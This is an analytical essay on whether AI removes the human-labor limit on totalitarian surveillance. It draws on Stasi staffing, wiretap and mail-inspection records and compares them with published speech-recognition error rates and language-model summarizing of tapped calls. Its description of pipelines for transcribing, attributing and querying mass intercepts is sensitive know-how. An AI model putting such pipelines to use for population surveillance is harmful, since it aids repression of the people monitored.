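# AI and the labor limits of totalitarian surveillance

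## The claim that surveillance was limited by labor

Totalitarian surveillance is a state's attempt to know what its whole population says and does, so that it can find opposition early and suppress it. In the twentieth century this was manual work. Officers opened letters, listened in on conversations, followed people through the streets and wrote down what neighbors and colleagues told them. Other officers read the reports and decided whom to act against. The best-documented case is the East German Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, whose files largely survived the end of the state. The Stasi had one of the largest secret police staffs on record relative to population, but even it could pay close attention to only part of the population.

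Several writers on AI and politics argue from this kind of history that the shortage of listeners and readers protected people, though nobody designed it to, and that AI is about to end that protection. The strongest version of their argument is that recording stopped being expensive years ago, but a recording is useless to a secret police until someone has listened to it, understood it and decided whether it matters. No state ever had enough people to do that for everyone. Software can now do the listening and reading, in as many copies as the state can pay for. On this view, that removes the labor bottleneck, meaning the limit that the number of available listeners, readers and analysts sets on how many people a state can monitor. A government could then watch its whole population as closely as it once watched a few thousand dissidents.

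### Cheap recording, scarce listeners

The part of the claim about recording is the easiest to check. *Recording Everything* (Villasenor, 2011) estimates what it would cost a dictatorship to store a country's communications. All the phone calls one person makes in a year fit in about 3.3 gigabytes, which cost about 17 cents to store at the time. For Syria, with 15 million people over the age of 14, storing a year of everyone's calls would have cost about $2.5 million. Villasenor expected that figure to drop to about $25,000 by 2020, because the price of disk storage had been falling tenfold roughly every four years. Storing the locations of a million people, recorded every five minutes for a year, would have cost a little over $50. Only video was still too expensive to store at scale. A year of footage from the 500,000 cameras planned for Chongqing, China, would have cost about $300 million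 to store, though Villasenor expected this to fall to $3 million by 2020.

Cheap storage also lets a state investigate the past of people it did not previously suspect. Villasenor compared a complete archive to a time machine, because police who arrest an unknown demonstrator can go back through months or years of that person's calls, journeys and meetings.

But people cannot listen to an archive of that size. Villasenor cites a report that Moammar Gadhafi's security services in Libya captured 30 to 40 million minutes of phone conversation a month. At 160 working hours a month, listening to all of it once would have taken between 3,100 and 4,200 people working full time, not counting the work of transcribing and comparing calls. Villasenor expected commercial software for searching and analyzing large data sets to help make up for the shortage of listeners.

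Volinz (2025), in *Authoritarian Surveillance*, calls this mismatch the most basic paradox of surveillance and writes that AI is resolving it "rapidly (and perhaps, wrongly)". The doubt is justified, because a system can clear a backlog and still be wrong about the people in it.

### Surveillance and spying

The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), identifies more exactly which part of the work still depended on human labor. He distinguishes spying from surveillance. A private detective who spies on someone plants a bug, taps the phone and reports what the person said. A detective who puts someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they talked to and what they bought. The internet made surveillance nearly free, because phones routinely log locations, credit cards log purchases and apps log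 contacts. Spying stayed expensive because, even when spyware got a government into a phone, somebody still had to sort through the conversations. Censors in China could block posts by keyword, but keyword filters were coarse and easy to get around.

Governments still buy cheap forms of surveillance. Cox (2026), in *ICE Is Paying AT&T to Dig Through a Mountain of Call Records*, reports from an internal document that the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, pays the phone company AT&T for "raw data and analytical services". Call records show who called whom and when, but not what anyone said.

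In Schneier's forecast, AI analyzes what people say. It can summarize an hour-long meeting in one page and sort millions of conversations by topic. An official could then ask who has discussed a particular subject in the past month, or who plans to attend a protest. Schneier conceded that the tools of 2023 missed important things and got others wrong, but he argued that human listeners do too, and that AI, unlike a human listener, can be copied a million times.

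A language model is an AI system trained on text that can summarize, classify, translate and answer questions about what people say or write. Developers run a very large amount of text through a program and repeatedly adjust the program until it predicts the next word well. They then train it further to follow instructions. Keyword search matches only words, so a filter for "strike" flags a baseball report as readily as a conversation about a factory strike. An official can ask a language model, in ordinary language, for calls in which workers discuss stopping work, and it can find calls in which nobody uses the word "strike". It can also return unrelated calls and explain the choice just as fluently.

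Schneier offered no data for his prediction, but three years is long enough to start checking it. The closest thing to a direct test comes from Israel. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) reports that the army's signals intelligence branch, Unit 8200, was training a language model on millions of Arabic conversations obtained by monitoring Palestinians in the occupied territories. The Guardian's account of the same investigation, which ran in the Irish Examiner as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, adds that the unit hoped the tool would transform its spying and that experts warned of bias and mistakes.

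There is less evidence from elsewhere. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) quotes the then heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6, who in 2024 described using AI for work "from summarisation to ideation" and for finding key information in masses of data. Summarizing is the task Schneier named. Beyond such statements, the group had to rely on leaks and procurement notices, so it says only that agencies "appear" to use AI to make sense of bulk data and can "likely" analyze sentiment and map relationships. Spy agencies have adopted AI, but it is much less clear that any government uses it to monitor the private speech of an entire population. The Israeli case comes closest, and it concerns people under military occupation whose phone network the occupier controls.

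### Five stages of monitoring

Monitoring can be divided into five stages. *Collecting* means obtaining the raw material, such as a call, a letter, footage or the record of a purchase. *Transcribing* turns that material into a record that can be filed, such as a typed account of a conversation. *Linking*, technically called record linkage, joins separate records, such as those of calls, travel and purchases, into one file on one person. *Judging* means deciding what the file means, such as whether a remark was a joke or a plan, and whether the person is worth pursuing. *Acting* is whatever the state then does, from a quiet word with an employer to an arrest.

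Collecting information once took a great deal of labor, since somebody had to follow the suspect or install the bug. Digital networks removed most of that work before language models existed. Databases replaced card indexes and likewise removed most of the work of linking records. In one of Schneier's examples, a computer can list every red sedan that drove down a certain road in the past month without anyone having watched the road.

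The labor shortage was worst in transcribing and judging. Transcribing took at least an hour of work for every hour of talk. Judging could go faster, but it required more skilled people, who knew the language and the local quarrels and had some sense of what the leadership feared that year. Schneier's "spying" covers these two stages, and language models can help with both. Officers to act on the findings were also scarce, and language models help least at this stage, because they can draft an arrest warrant but people still have to make the arrest.

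Some descriptions of current surveillance systems overlook the human labor still involved. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (Friend, Reid and colleagues, 2025) lists four features that modern surveillance and censorship systems share: massive data ingestion, black-box inference, automated decisions and no human in the loop. This description is fair for some actions. Automated takedown of social media posts, one of the paper's examples, doesn't require anyone to approve each removal, but interrogation still requires people.

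The main objection to the labor argument is that AI shifts the need for labor from listening to checking. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) accept that AI can make repression cheaper, at least in the short run. But if a regime lets software judge on its own, even a small error rate across a whole country will produce thousands of wrong accusations. If officers verify each alert instead, the alerts pile up and the regime starts to lose the speed that made AI attractive. Much then depends on how often the software errs and whether punishing innocent people harms the regime. Anastasopoulos and Lian think it does, by causing grievance and eventually protest. A government willing to accept those consequences could skip much of the checking.

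### Two limits that are easy to confuse

A secret police needs its staff to cooperate, as well as enough of them to do the work. The cooperation constraint is the limit that arises because the people who do the monitoring and repressing can refuse, leak, shirk or defect. Discussions of "human labor" often conflate this with the labor bottleneck, although easing one can worsen the other. For example, hiring another thousand officers eases the bottleneck but adds a thousand people who might leak information.

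In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the broadest recent version of the argument, covering both limits. He writes that autocracies today need humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be, but AI-enabled autocracies would have no such limits. On labor, he writes that it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation held in public. The volume of recordings used to make them hard to exploit, but AI could transcribe and interpret them to infer the loyalties of most citizens. If so, the shortage of listeners provided protection that people assumed came from the law. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, raises a related worry about existing programs, arguing that language models erode the rules meant to protect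 Americans' civil liberties when agencies gather foreign intelligence.

Amodei's two claims depend on different technologies, however. Sorting conversations takes a language model, but doing without obedient humans takes something like the fully autonomous drone swarms that he lists as a separate danger, and he notes that drone warfare is not yet fully autonomous. His forecast that a powerful AI could detect pockets of disloyalty and "stamp them out before they grow" depends on software to detect them and on weapons or obedient police to stamp them out.

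Unit 8200 is also an example of the labor limit easing while the need for cooperation remains. The unit stored Palestinians' mobile calls on Microsoft's cloud platform, according to reporting collected in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, and its officers could play back the conversations of a much larger pool of ordinary civilians than before. The shortage of labor was easing too, because a language model was being trained to work through such material. But the unit still depended on the cooperation of its own people and its supplier. Three sources from the unit described the system to reporters, who also had leaked Microsoft files. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* (2025) records that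 in September 2025 the company cut off the unit's use of some of its technology for breaking its terms of service. This is good evidence that the cooperation constraint exists, but weaker evidence that it stops surveillance, since a unit that loses one supplier may find another.

A dictator with two hundred completely loyal officers would have their full cooperation but could still listen to only a few hundred people.

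### Totalitarian rule, authoritarian rule and entrenchment

How much the labor bottleneck matters depends on what a government wants to know. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) gives the usual definition of authoritarianism as a political system with limited pluralism, competition or accountability of the executive. The definition draws partly on the political scientist Juan Linz, whose 1964 essay on Franco's Spain is a founding text on the subject. An authoritarian government of this kind may tolerate a church, private business and much grumbling, so long as nobody organizes against it. Totalitarian rule leaves no independent organization standing, holds the population to an official ideology and treats private opinion as the state's business. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union are the standard examples.

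An ordinary authoritarian government can manage by watching its known opponents, which may take only a modest police force. A totalitarian government tries to watch everybody, so it runs short of labor much sooner. Sania and colleagues also apply the word "authoritarian" to practices, and they find such practices around AI systems in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands as well as in Israel, China and Russia. They state that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labor of surveillance at scale, but they take this claim from earlier work and do not measure it.

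Entrenchment means that a regime becomes harder to remove, whether by revolt, by insiders, or through succession when a ruler dies or steps down. A government can become far more intrusive without becoming more entrenched. East Germany, for example, collapsed in 1989, when the Stasi was at about its largest.

The labor argument leaves three questions open, and a yes to one does not settle the next. The first is whether a government can afford full coverage, including the machines that interpret speech as well as the disks that store it. The second is whether surveillance works without many willing people, such as informants who hear what microphones miss and officers who make arrests. The third is whether it keeps rulers in power.

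## How many people the Stasi needed to listen, read and inform

At the end of October 1989, the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time officers in a country of about 16.4 million people, or one officer for every 180 inhabitants. The KGB had one officer for every nearly 600 inhabitants of the Soviet Union. Jens Gieseke gives these figures in a chapter of Münkel's *Staatssicherheit* (2015), an essay collection published by the federal agency that kept the Stasi's files.

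The Stasi had about 16,000 officers in 1956 and grew fastest between 1968 and 1982. Gieseke attributes this rapid growth to détente, the easing of relations between East and West. West German relatives could visit again, Western correspondents reported from East Berlin, and young people on the two sides wrote to each other. The ruling party, the SED, saw enemy influence in all this contact and wanted it watched, so the Stasi hired more people. From 1983 it could add only a few, because the state was running out of money.

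The Stasi's ratio of one employee to every 180 East Germans overstates how many people carried out surveillance, because its 91,000 staff included border passport inspectors, soldiers of a guard regiment and sales assistants in the housing compound where the party leaders lived. According to Gieseke, only a fairly small share of the staff had worked directly on dissidents, critical writers and the churches since the 1960s. Mass surveillance and its bureaucracy occupied more and more of the rest.

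### The disputed number of informants

Besides its officers, the Stasi had informants, whom it called unofficial collaborators, or IMs. The usual figure for the final years is 189,000. Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland einig Spitzelland* (2010), an account of a talk by the researcher Helmut Müller-Enbergs, puts this at one for every 89 inhabitants. With full-time officers, the total comes to about 280,000 people, or one in 59 inhabitants.

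The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk challenged the figure in his 2013 book *Stasi konkret* and argued for about 109,000. When members of parliament asked which number was right, the government explained the difference in its reply, Deutscher Bundestag's *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter des Ministeriums für Staatssicherheit* (2013). The Stasi's own count for the end of 1988 was 109,281. That count left out about 30,000 files on people who lent the Stasi a flat, a telephone or a postal address for secret meetings and messages, and about 33,000 "social collaborators for security", citizens publicly known to be loyal to the state. Researchers had added both groups, plus about 15,000 informants of the foreign intelligence branch. The government conceded that the Stasi might already have included these informants in its 109,281, in which case the higher total counts them twice.

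*Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014), a report by the Stasi records agency (BStU), describes a sample of 872 files on secret flats and similar premises, of which 502 were complete enough to use. Almost half of those, 245, involved no informant, because the Stasi had rented the place itself under a cover story or had an arrangement with another institution. The other 257 concerned a recruited civilian, but only 71 of them contained any reports by that person. The agency also read the files of all 144 social collaborators in one county, Nordhausen. Thirteen files contained no reports, 51 collaborators had reported only on matters at work, and 43 had also reported on people they knew from their free time.

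The agency kept the higher total anyway. It had no reliable way to subtract the empty files, and its sample was probably skewed, since officers had been able to destroy active files selectively in the autumn of 1989. But it warned that the Stasi's statistics counted informant files, many of which had lain untouched for long periods.

The lower figure is the better measure of labor, because someone who lends out a spare room twice a month makes an informant's work easier but doesn't hear anything. By that count, there was one informant for every 150 inhabitants, and an unknown number of those informants were inactive. According to Bernd Florath's chapter in Münkel, just under 4,000 informants had the job of infiltrating groups that the Stasi considered hostile.

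### From an order to a report

Department 26, which tapped telephones and bugged rooms inside East Germany, left better records of its workload than the Stasi's informants did. It began in the early 1950s as a section of about twenty people. *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren*, Schmole's history of the department based on its own papers, puts its staff at the end of 1989 at a little over 400 in Berlin and about 600 in the districts. Most were communications technicians, electronics workers and telephone mechanics, so the number whose main job was listening must have been well under 1,000. One of the Berlin units that evaluated calls had 28 people at the end.

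Department 26 carried out taps mainly at the request of other Stasi units, such as one investigating a pastor. Erich Mielke, the minister, set out the procedure in a 1984 instruction, which is reproduced in the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of the ministry's documents. A department head or the head of a district administration normally had to approve the request, and tapping foreigners or people in prominent positions required special consent. The requesting unit also had to share any information it had that would help Department 26 choose a method.

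Undercover officers or informants then had to connect the line inside the switching centers of the East German post office, which ran the telephone network. The experts who dismantled the department after 1989 estimated that it had more than a thousand informants among the telephone staff, so it depended on about as many outsiders as employees.

The Stasi recorded a tapped conversation at a listening post. An evaluator listened to the recording, wrote out all or part of it, depending on the order, and entered the speakers in a card index. The unit that had asked for the tap received a transcript or a summary, but rarely the tape.

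Tape was scarce, so Department 26 kept recordings only briefly before erasing them. Typing up a conversation freed the tape for the next one. The Stasi therefore had nothing like the archive that Villasenor compared to a time machine. If an evaluator judged a conversation harmless in 1982, an officer usually could not go back to it in 1985, after the speaker had become a suspect.

Bugging a room took even more work. Schmole describes how five officers went to a single flat in East Berlin one afternoon in April 1983 to prepare it for listening. In the first nine months of 1989, the Leipzig branch carried out 137 similar operations, installing cameras and other devices in homes and offices, and intercepted almost 250,000 telephone calls.

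### Recorders that ran by themselves

In the 1950s, evaluators wrote down calls by hand as they happened, so each person could follow only one conversation at a time. Tape recorders, introduced in the mid-1960s, let them listen later but didn't necessarily save time. Evaluators had to replay a tape several times to separate anything politically useful from talk about relatives and their troubles.

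The first recorders needed someone to operate them. Schmole reports that by the mid-1960s the department was already testing machines that switched on when a caller lifted the receiver. The Stasi-Mediathek dates the use of automatic recorders to 1978. By the mid-1980s evaluators had a fully automatic desk that could run up to six recordings. The equipment logged when each call began and ended and stored the number dialed even when nobody answered.

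In 1986 a standard system called CEKO replaced the various older devices. Each unit could tap up to five telephone subscribers at once, identify the numbers and record unattended for up to 120 minutes. The Stasi had equipped the district capitals by 1988 but never finished supplying the smaller county offices.

These machines took over some work at the collecting stage and a little of the linking, since a logged number could be traced to a name and address. They couldn't pick out which conversations were of interest. In 1969 the Stasi had begun testing data-processing programs meant to sift telephone traffic systematically for such material, but evaluators were still doing that work twenty years later.

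Sources differ on how much the Stasi could record by the end. Schmole writes that it could run nearly 20,000 taps at once in East Berlin alone. Arno Polzin, in another chapter of Münkel, puts the limit at 4,000 simultaneous calls and appears to mean the whole Stasi. The two may be counting different things, such as lines the Stasi could connect and calls it could record, but neither explains the figure in enough detail to tell. In practice, the Stasi could not reach even the lower number. Polzin writes that it had far too few staff to keep the equipment running and, above all, to evaluate what it picked up.

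### What the call counts show

Schmole found three sets of figures that put a number of calls beside a number of transcripts.

| Unit and period | Calls | Transcripts | Transcripts per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Berlin evaluation unit, October 28, 1978 | 783 | 189 | 24 |
| Leipzig district, January to September 1989 | 248,325 | 14,945 | 6.0 |
| Karl-Marx-Stadt district, January to September 1989 | 444,000 | 10,266 | 2.3 |

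The Berlin unit was listening to 14 lines between East and West Berlin. From 783 calls it extracted 33 items it considered operationally significant and 92 reports of moods and opinions. The significant items included one planned escape to the West, four applications to emigrate that the authorities regarded as unlawful, and eight contacts worth following up. The unit therefore found about one significant item for every 24 calls, even on cross-border lines, where the Stasi had most reason to expect them. The day may not have been typical, because it was a Saturday and the department's report reads like the record of a special effort.

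The table can't show whether the Stasi transcribed a smaller share of calls over time as machines recorded more than people could read. Its last column falls from 24 transcripts per hundred calls to two, but the 1978 unit worked on a few promising lines for one day, while the 1989 figures cover whole districts for nine months. Schmole gives no transcript count for the same office at two different dates.

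Interception grew quickly in Leipzig. The district recorded 177,702 calls in all of 1985. In 1989 it passed that number well before the end of September, and its monthly rate was 86 percent higher than in 1985. The CEKO equipment arrived between those two years.

In the district of Karl-Marx-Stadt, the Stasi intercepted almost 80 percent more calls than in Leipzig but produced about 30 percent fewer transcripts. The number of people available to type, rather than the number of calls, may have limited how many transcripts each office produced. But Karl-Marx-Stadt also wrote 1,599 summary reports to Leipzig's 362, so its evaluators may have preferred summaries. The calls it intercepted may also have contained less worth transcribing.

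These ratios don't show how many calls went unheard. An evaluator who listened to a birthday greeting and didn't write it down had done the job properly, and most of the 97 or 98 percent of calls in Karl-Marx-Stadt that left no transcript may have been of that kind. If the average call lasted three minutes, which is a guess, the 444,000 calls came to 22,200 hours of talk. At 160 working hours a month, about 15 people could have listened to all of it once in nine months. The department's 600 district staff were spread over 14 districts, an average of 43 each, and most were technicians. Listening to every call once would therefore have been difficult, but perhaps possible. Typing them all up, at four hours of work for each hour of talk, would have taken about 60 more people, which is more than the entire staff of an average district office.

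On these assumptions, the Stasi perhaps had enough staff to skim most of the telephone calls it recorded, but it could study only a small part of them carefully. Polzin notes that every telephone tap was tied to a particular person or number, so the recorded calls were already a selection. Rostock, at the bottom of the same statistics, reported only 6,030 intercepted calls in nine months, or about 22 a day for the whole district.

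### The reorganization of 1983

Department 26 showed the clearest signs of overload a few years earlier, when it was monitoring calls within East Germany and also working against targets in the West, mainly West Germany and West Berlin. It did both jobs until 1983, and both were growing. East and West Germany had expanded their telephone connections in the early 1970s, and orders for taps rose sharply. Dozens of countries were opening embassies in East Berlin, while East Germany's new missions abroad needed protection against foreign bugs.

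By the early 1980s, work against the West had left Department 26 without the staff or means to carry out its orders at home, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. In 1983 Mielke transferred that work to Main Department III, which handled radio intelligence. Department 26 continued to monitor the domestic telephone network.

This looks like the labor bottleneck, but the account describes shortages of both people and means and doesn't indicate which was worse. The Stasi responded by dividing the work and putting far more people on the larger part, rather than by watching less. In 1989 Main Department III had over 2,300 staff in its central organization and more than 600 in the districts, about three times as many as Department 26. Main Department III's staff worked from about 270 sites, many along the West German border and around West Berlin, where they could pick up radio and telephone traffic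 on the other side.

### Reading the mail

Department M, which checked letters and parcels, was about twice the size of Department 26. In October 1989 it had 2,192 officers, 516 in Berlin and 1,676 in the districts, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. It could also screen much more communication, because a trained sorter can check the name, address, postmark and handwriting on an envelope in seconds, while a listener has to hear a call to learn much about it.

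In principle, all of the country's mail passed through the department's checkpoints in the 15 main sorting offices. The post office listed the checkpoint rooms as its own "Department 12", and ordinary postal workers could not enter them. Inside, Stasi officers in postal uniforms checked letters against large boards of wanted names and addresses, and looked for particular handwriting and suspicious features on the envelopes.

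As a rule, the Stasi paid closer attention to all international mail, letters to and from East Berlin and the district capitals, and letters from mailboxes along the transit routes that Western travelers used. It also concentrated on places where people had shown signs of resistance. A unit could ask for control of the mail of one person, a house, a street, a whole town, a factory's workforce or an entire profession.

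Couriers took the selected letters to a Stasi building, where staff steamed them open, searched them for valuables, copied what mattered, and resealed or confiscated them. They normally had twelve hours to return a letter to the post. The names of senders and recipients went into a card index, which officers supplemented with information from the police register of residents. This gave the Stasi a record of who wrote to whom, which could grow even when a letter contained nothing of interest.

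There is no reliable figure for how many letters the Stasi opened each day nationwide. Polzin, in Münkel, cites an internal Stasi thesis reporting that in the 1970s one sorter checked 4,000 to 6,000 items per shift and one evaluator read about 800 letters a day. Over eight hours, that allows five to seven seconds per envelope and 36 seconds per letter. Five seconds is plausible for an envelope, but Polzin doubts the figure of 800 letters, with good reason, since the letters varied in handwriting and length and the evaluators had an ever longer list of things to look for.

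The other available figure comes from Leipzig, where machines in the 1980s could open and close up to 1,000 letters per shift. If evaluators had really read 800 letters a day, one could almost have kept up with the machines. At a more believable two minutes per letter, the district would have needed four or five readers per shift, plus people to run the machines. Polzin warns against multiplying Leipzig's capacity by the number of districts, because the Stasi didn't have the staff to use that capacity everywhere.

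The Stasi introduced automatic letter openers, sealing machines and X-ray equipment from the 1970s on, but the staff of Department M, which inspected mail, still grew by 41.5 percent between 1979 and 1983. Contacts with the West were increasing in those years, so there would have been more mail to check even without the machines. But opening letters faster also gave the readers more to read, so the Stasi hired more of them. In 1984 it also merged the separate service that searched parcels into Department M, partly to avoid duplicate work.

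### Secret police with fewer people

Other dictatorships managed with far fewer officers. The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, had roughly 7,000 staff in the late 1930s for a population of more than 65 million, about one for every 9,000 to 10,000 people. It depended heavily on denunciations. The historian Robert Gellately studied the surviving Gestapo files in Würzburg and found that tips from ordinary citizens had started a large share of the cases, especially those about forbidden contact with Jews. Neighbors and colleagues did much of the watching without pay and made the first decision about whom to report.

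The Stasi received denunciations too, but according to Florath it relied on them less and less. Denouncers had their own motives, and their reports were often wrong. The Stasi preferred informers whom it had selected, vetted and instructed, and whom an officer met regularly. This gave it some control over whom it heard about, but it took a great deal of officers' time, which the Gestapo had not had to spend.

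Romania's Securitate was also much smaller than the Stasi relative to population. In 1989 it had around 15,000 staff, not counting its uniformed troops, in a country of about 23 million, or roughly one for every 1,500 people. The comparison overstates the difference a little, because the Stasi's 91,000 staff include its guard regiment. Romanians still had good reason to fear the Securitate, and many assumed it was listening even when it wasn't.

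These comparisons weaken the labor argument as it applies to frightening a population or destroying known opponents, since a regime can do both with a far smaller staff than the Stasi's. It needs a staff of that size to find out what people who have attracted no attention are saying, without waiting for a neighbor to come forward. Florath traces the growth of the informant network to the wish to know this. The party leadership never forgot that the Stasi had given no warning of the workers' uprising that spread across East Germany in June 1953.

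### Telephones, tape and hard currency

People were not the only thing the Stasi was short of. Department 26 liked Western tape recorders, which East Germany had to buy with Western money. As the country's foreign debt grew in the 1980s, that money ran out. The recorders it already had were hard to maintain because spare parts also came from the West, and Schmole found many proposals by staff for ways around the problem. The department ended up developing equipment with other Stasi units and East German factories, and years passed before the first computer-assisted listening stations were ready. (Mail control, by contrast, brought hard currency in. Between 1984 and 1989 the Stasi took about 32 million West German marks out of people's letters and parcels for the state budget.)

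For much of the department's history, a shortage of equipment may have limited it as much as a shortage of labor did. The two are hard to separate, because a lack of spare parts made more work for technicians, who made up most of the staff. The best evidence for separating them comes from the CEKO system, which made recording much easier. After it was introduced, the rate of interceptions in Leipzig nearly doubled, which suggests that a lack of machines had been holding it down. Reading was then the more obvious limit, and Polzin says that in this period the staff could not have evaluated what the equipment was able to collect.

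The Stasi could not simply hire as many people as it needed. It paid well, but it rejected people who applied on their own initiative because it suspected them of being spies. Recruits and their families had to give up personal contacts in the West. In the later decades, more than half of new officers were the children of officials, many of whom worked for the Stasi. In the 1980s, even young people from these families became less willing to accept the rules. By then, the budget crisis had almost stopped staff growth. The labor shortage therefore came from a lack of both money and people the Stasi was willing to trust.

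The telephone network limited what the Stasi could overhear, regardless of how many people it employed. At the end of the 1980s the post office had 1.3 million unfilled applications for a telephone, and applicants waited ten years or more. Some of its equipment dated from the 1920s. People who did have a telephone often guessed that the Stasi was listening and watched what they said. Software that could transcribe and summarize every call would have relieved the evaluators in Karl-Marx-Stadt, but the Stasi would still have needed bugs or informants to hear what people said in homes without a telephone.

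## How machines turn speech, text and video into reports on people

An automated system divides the work of a Stasi evaluator among separate programs. One turns sound into text, another marks who is speaking, and a third translates if the officers don't know the language. A language model then sorts the transcripts, summarizes them and answers questions about them. Other programs do similar work on video, and a database links the results to a person. Each program works from the output of the one before it, so a transcription error can reach an officer in a fluent summary.

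### Turning speech into text

Testers measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the program's transcript with a careful human one, count the words that are wrong, missing or added, and divide by the number of words in the human transcript. Professional human transcribers had error rates of 5 to 6 percent when Microsoft and IBM tested them in 2016 and 2017 on recorded American phone calls between strangers.

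On clear English, machines now come close to that. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven live transcription systems on 73 messages that one person read aloud in a quiet room. Error rates ran from 3.9 to 13.6 percent. Conversation is harder to transcribe because people break off and restart sentences. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) collected 129 hours of role-played customer calls in 14 English accents and ran 12 freely available models on them. The models' average error rates ranged from 8 to 16 percent. Across models, the average was lowest for Australian speakers (6 percent) and highest for Singaporean speakers (15 percent). Most of the speakers sat in quiet rooms and all of them knew they were being recorded, so tapped calls are probably harder to transcribe.

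Background talk causes far more transcription errors than an accent does. Mansoor's team also tested the systems on recordings in which a distant microphone picks up a sentence while several other people are talking, which is more like a bugged café than a telephone call. Every system got at least 39 percent of the words wrong, and the worst got 95 percent wrong. The systems had to work live, whereas an agency with a recording can take its time and try again. But most of the errors were missing words, and a transcript may not show where words are missing, so an officer reading it may not realize that half of the conversation is absent.

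How accurately machines transcribe Arabic depends heavily on the dialect. People write and broadcast in Modern Standard Arabic but talk to each other in regional dialects, which differ from it in vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar. In October 2026, Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues compared twelve systems on 120 hours of Arabic in *Sada-ASR*. They work for the company that makes the system that came first on most dialects, though Microsoft's beat it on Lebanese. The table lists their Arabic results below the English ones.

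| Speech | Best system, word error rate (%) | Worst system, word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English, messages read in a quiet room | 3.9 | 13.6 |
| English, call-center talk in 14 accents | 8.3 | 16.0 |
| English, distant microphone with others talking | 38.7 | 94.9 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 9.5 | 31.6 |
| Syrian Arabic | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Lebanese Arabic | 23.1 | 56.7 |

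Even for a single dialect, error rates vary a great deal with the recordings, so an agency that relied on one paper could badly misjudge its own system. On Emirati Arabic, the twelve systems in Khaled's test had error rates of 19 to 45 percent, while the eleven in Mansoor's test, which used only 20 clips from another collection, had 49 to 62 percent. For the Levantine dialects, which include Syrian, Lebanese and Palestinian, *Almieyar* (2026) reports error rates of 33.6 percent for the best system, an OpenAI model, and 45.3 percent for the runner-up.

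Some of the Arabic errors are harmless. The dialects have no standard spelling, so a program can recognize a word correctly and still be marked wrong for spelling it differently from the tester. *Almieyar* found that many errors involved weak letters and short grammatical particles and left the rest of the word intact, so a reader could often still follow the meaning. But Arabic often expresses "not" with a short word or ending of this kind, and losing it can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

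Transcription systems fail on other languages in ways that an error rate doesn't capture well. In Mansoor's test, several systems wrote Urdu in the script used for Hindi, and one wrote it in Latin letters. The words may have been right, but an officer searching in Urdu script would have found nothing. When a recording switched between English and another language but the user had selected only English, three of the systems lost the other language in at least 86 percent of cases.

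The results on dialects are poor partly because there are too few recordings to train on. *Arab Voices* (Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) brings together 31 Arabic speech collections. Two that are mainly in Modern Standard Arabic have more than 1,000 hours each, but there are only 98 hours of telephone conversation from the Gulf and 40 from Iraq. A state that taps its own telephone network has plenty of the dialect recordings that outside developers lack. If a determined government also has the engineers to train its own system, that system may make fewer errors than published rates suggest.

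An agency with a backlog of millions of calls also needs to transcribe them quickly. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared 86 speech recognition systems in *Open ASR Leaderboard* and found that the most accurate designs were not the fastest, so the agency may have to give up some accuracy to get through all the calls.

### Who said it, and which mistakes matter

A phone company can record the two ends of a call separately, which largely settles who said what. In a room with one microphone, a program has to tell the voices apart by their sound. In *Omnilingual-MsASR*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 297 video excerpts in six languages, some of them half an hour long. The models credited 9 percent of the speaking time to the wrong person when there were two speakers, and 26 percent when there were seven or more. A small specialized program did better than nearly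 all of the big general models, but it had an advantage because the team had used it to draft the answer key.

For a secret police, attributing speech to the wrong person can be worse than missing a sentence. If a program attributes a joke about the president to the wrong dinner guest, that guest's file will contain a quotation, with a date and place, that the guest never said.

The word error rate counts every word equally, so it is a poor measure of how much harm a mistake will do. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, measured that harm in voice assistants, which turn a spoken request into a command for another program. The assistants produced the right command 82 percent of the time with perfect transcripts and 72 to 75 percent of the time with machine transcripts. When the researchers deliberately changed a number or a negation in the transcripts, accuracy fell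 by 22 to 26 percentage points, while comparable changes to less important words lowered it by 1 to 3 points. Judging a suspect is a different task from carrying out a spoken request, but it can also depend on whether the transcript gets a "not" right.

Transcription programs can also write things that nobody said. *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, found invented phrases or sentences in about 1 percent of transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Of those inventions, 38 percent were harmful, for instance because they described violence. In Khaled's test, Whisper, which is now an old model, produced 131 transcripts that were more than five times too long, out of nearly 54,000, while the company's own system produced none. Newer programs seem to invent less, but secret police look for violent talk, so even rare inventions that describe violence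 would tend to reach an officer.

### Questions to an archive

Once conversations are text, an officer can ask a language model which workers at one factory have become angrier since the spring, and get a paragraph in reply. An archive of millions of calls is too large for a model to read at once, so in practice a search program first picks out the passages most likely to be relevant, and the model reads only those. The answer can be wrong because the search missed a relevant call or because the model misread the calls it received. The reply sounds just as confident in either case, so the officer has to go back to the recordings to check it.

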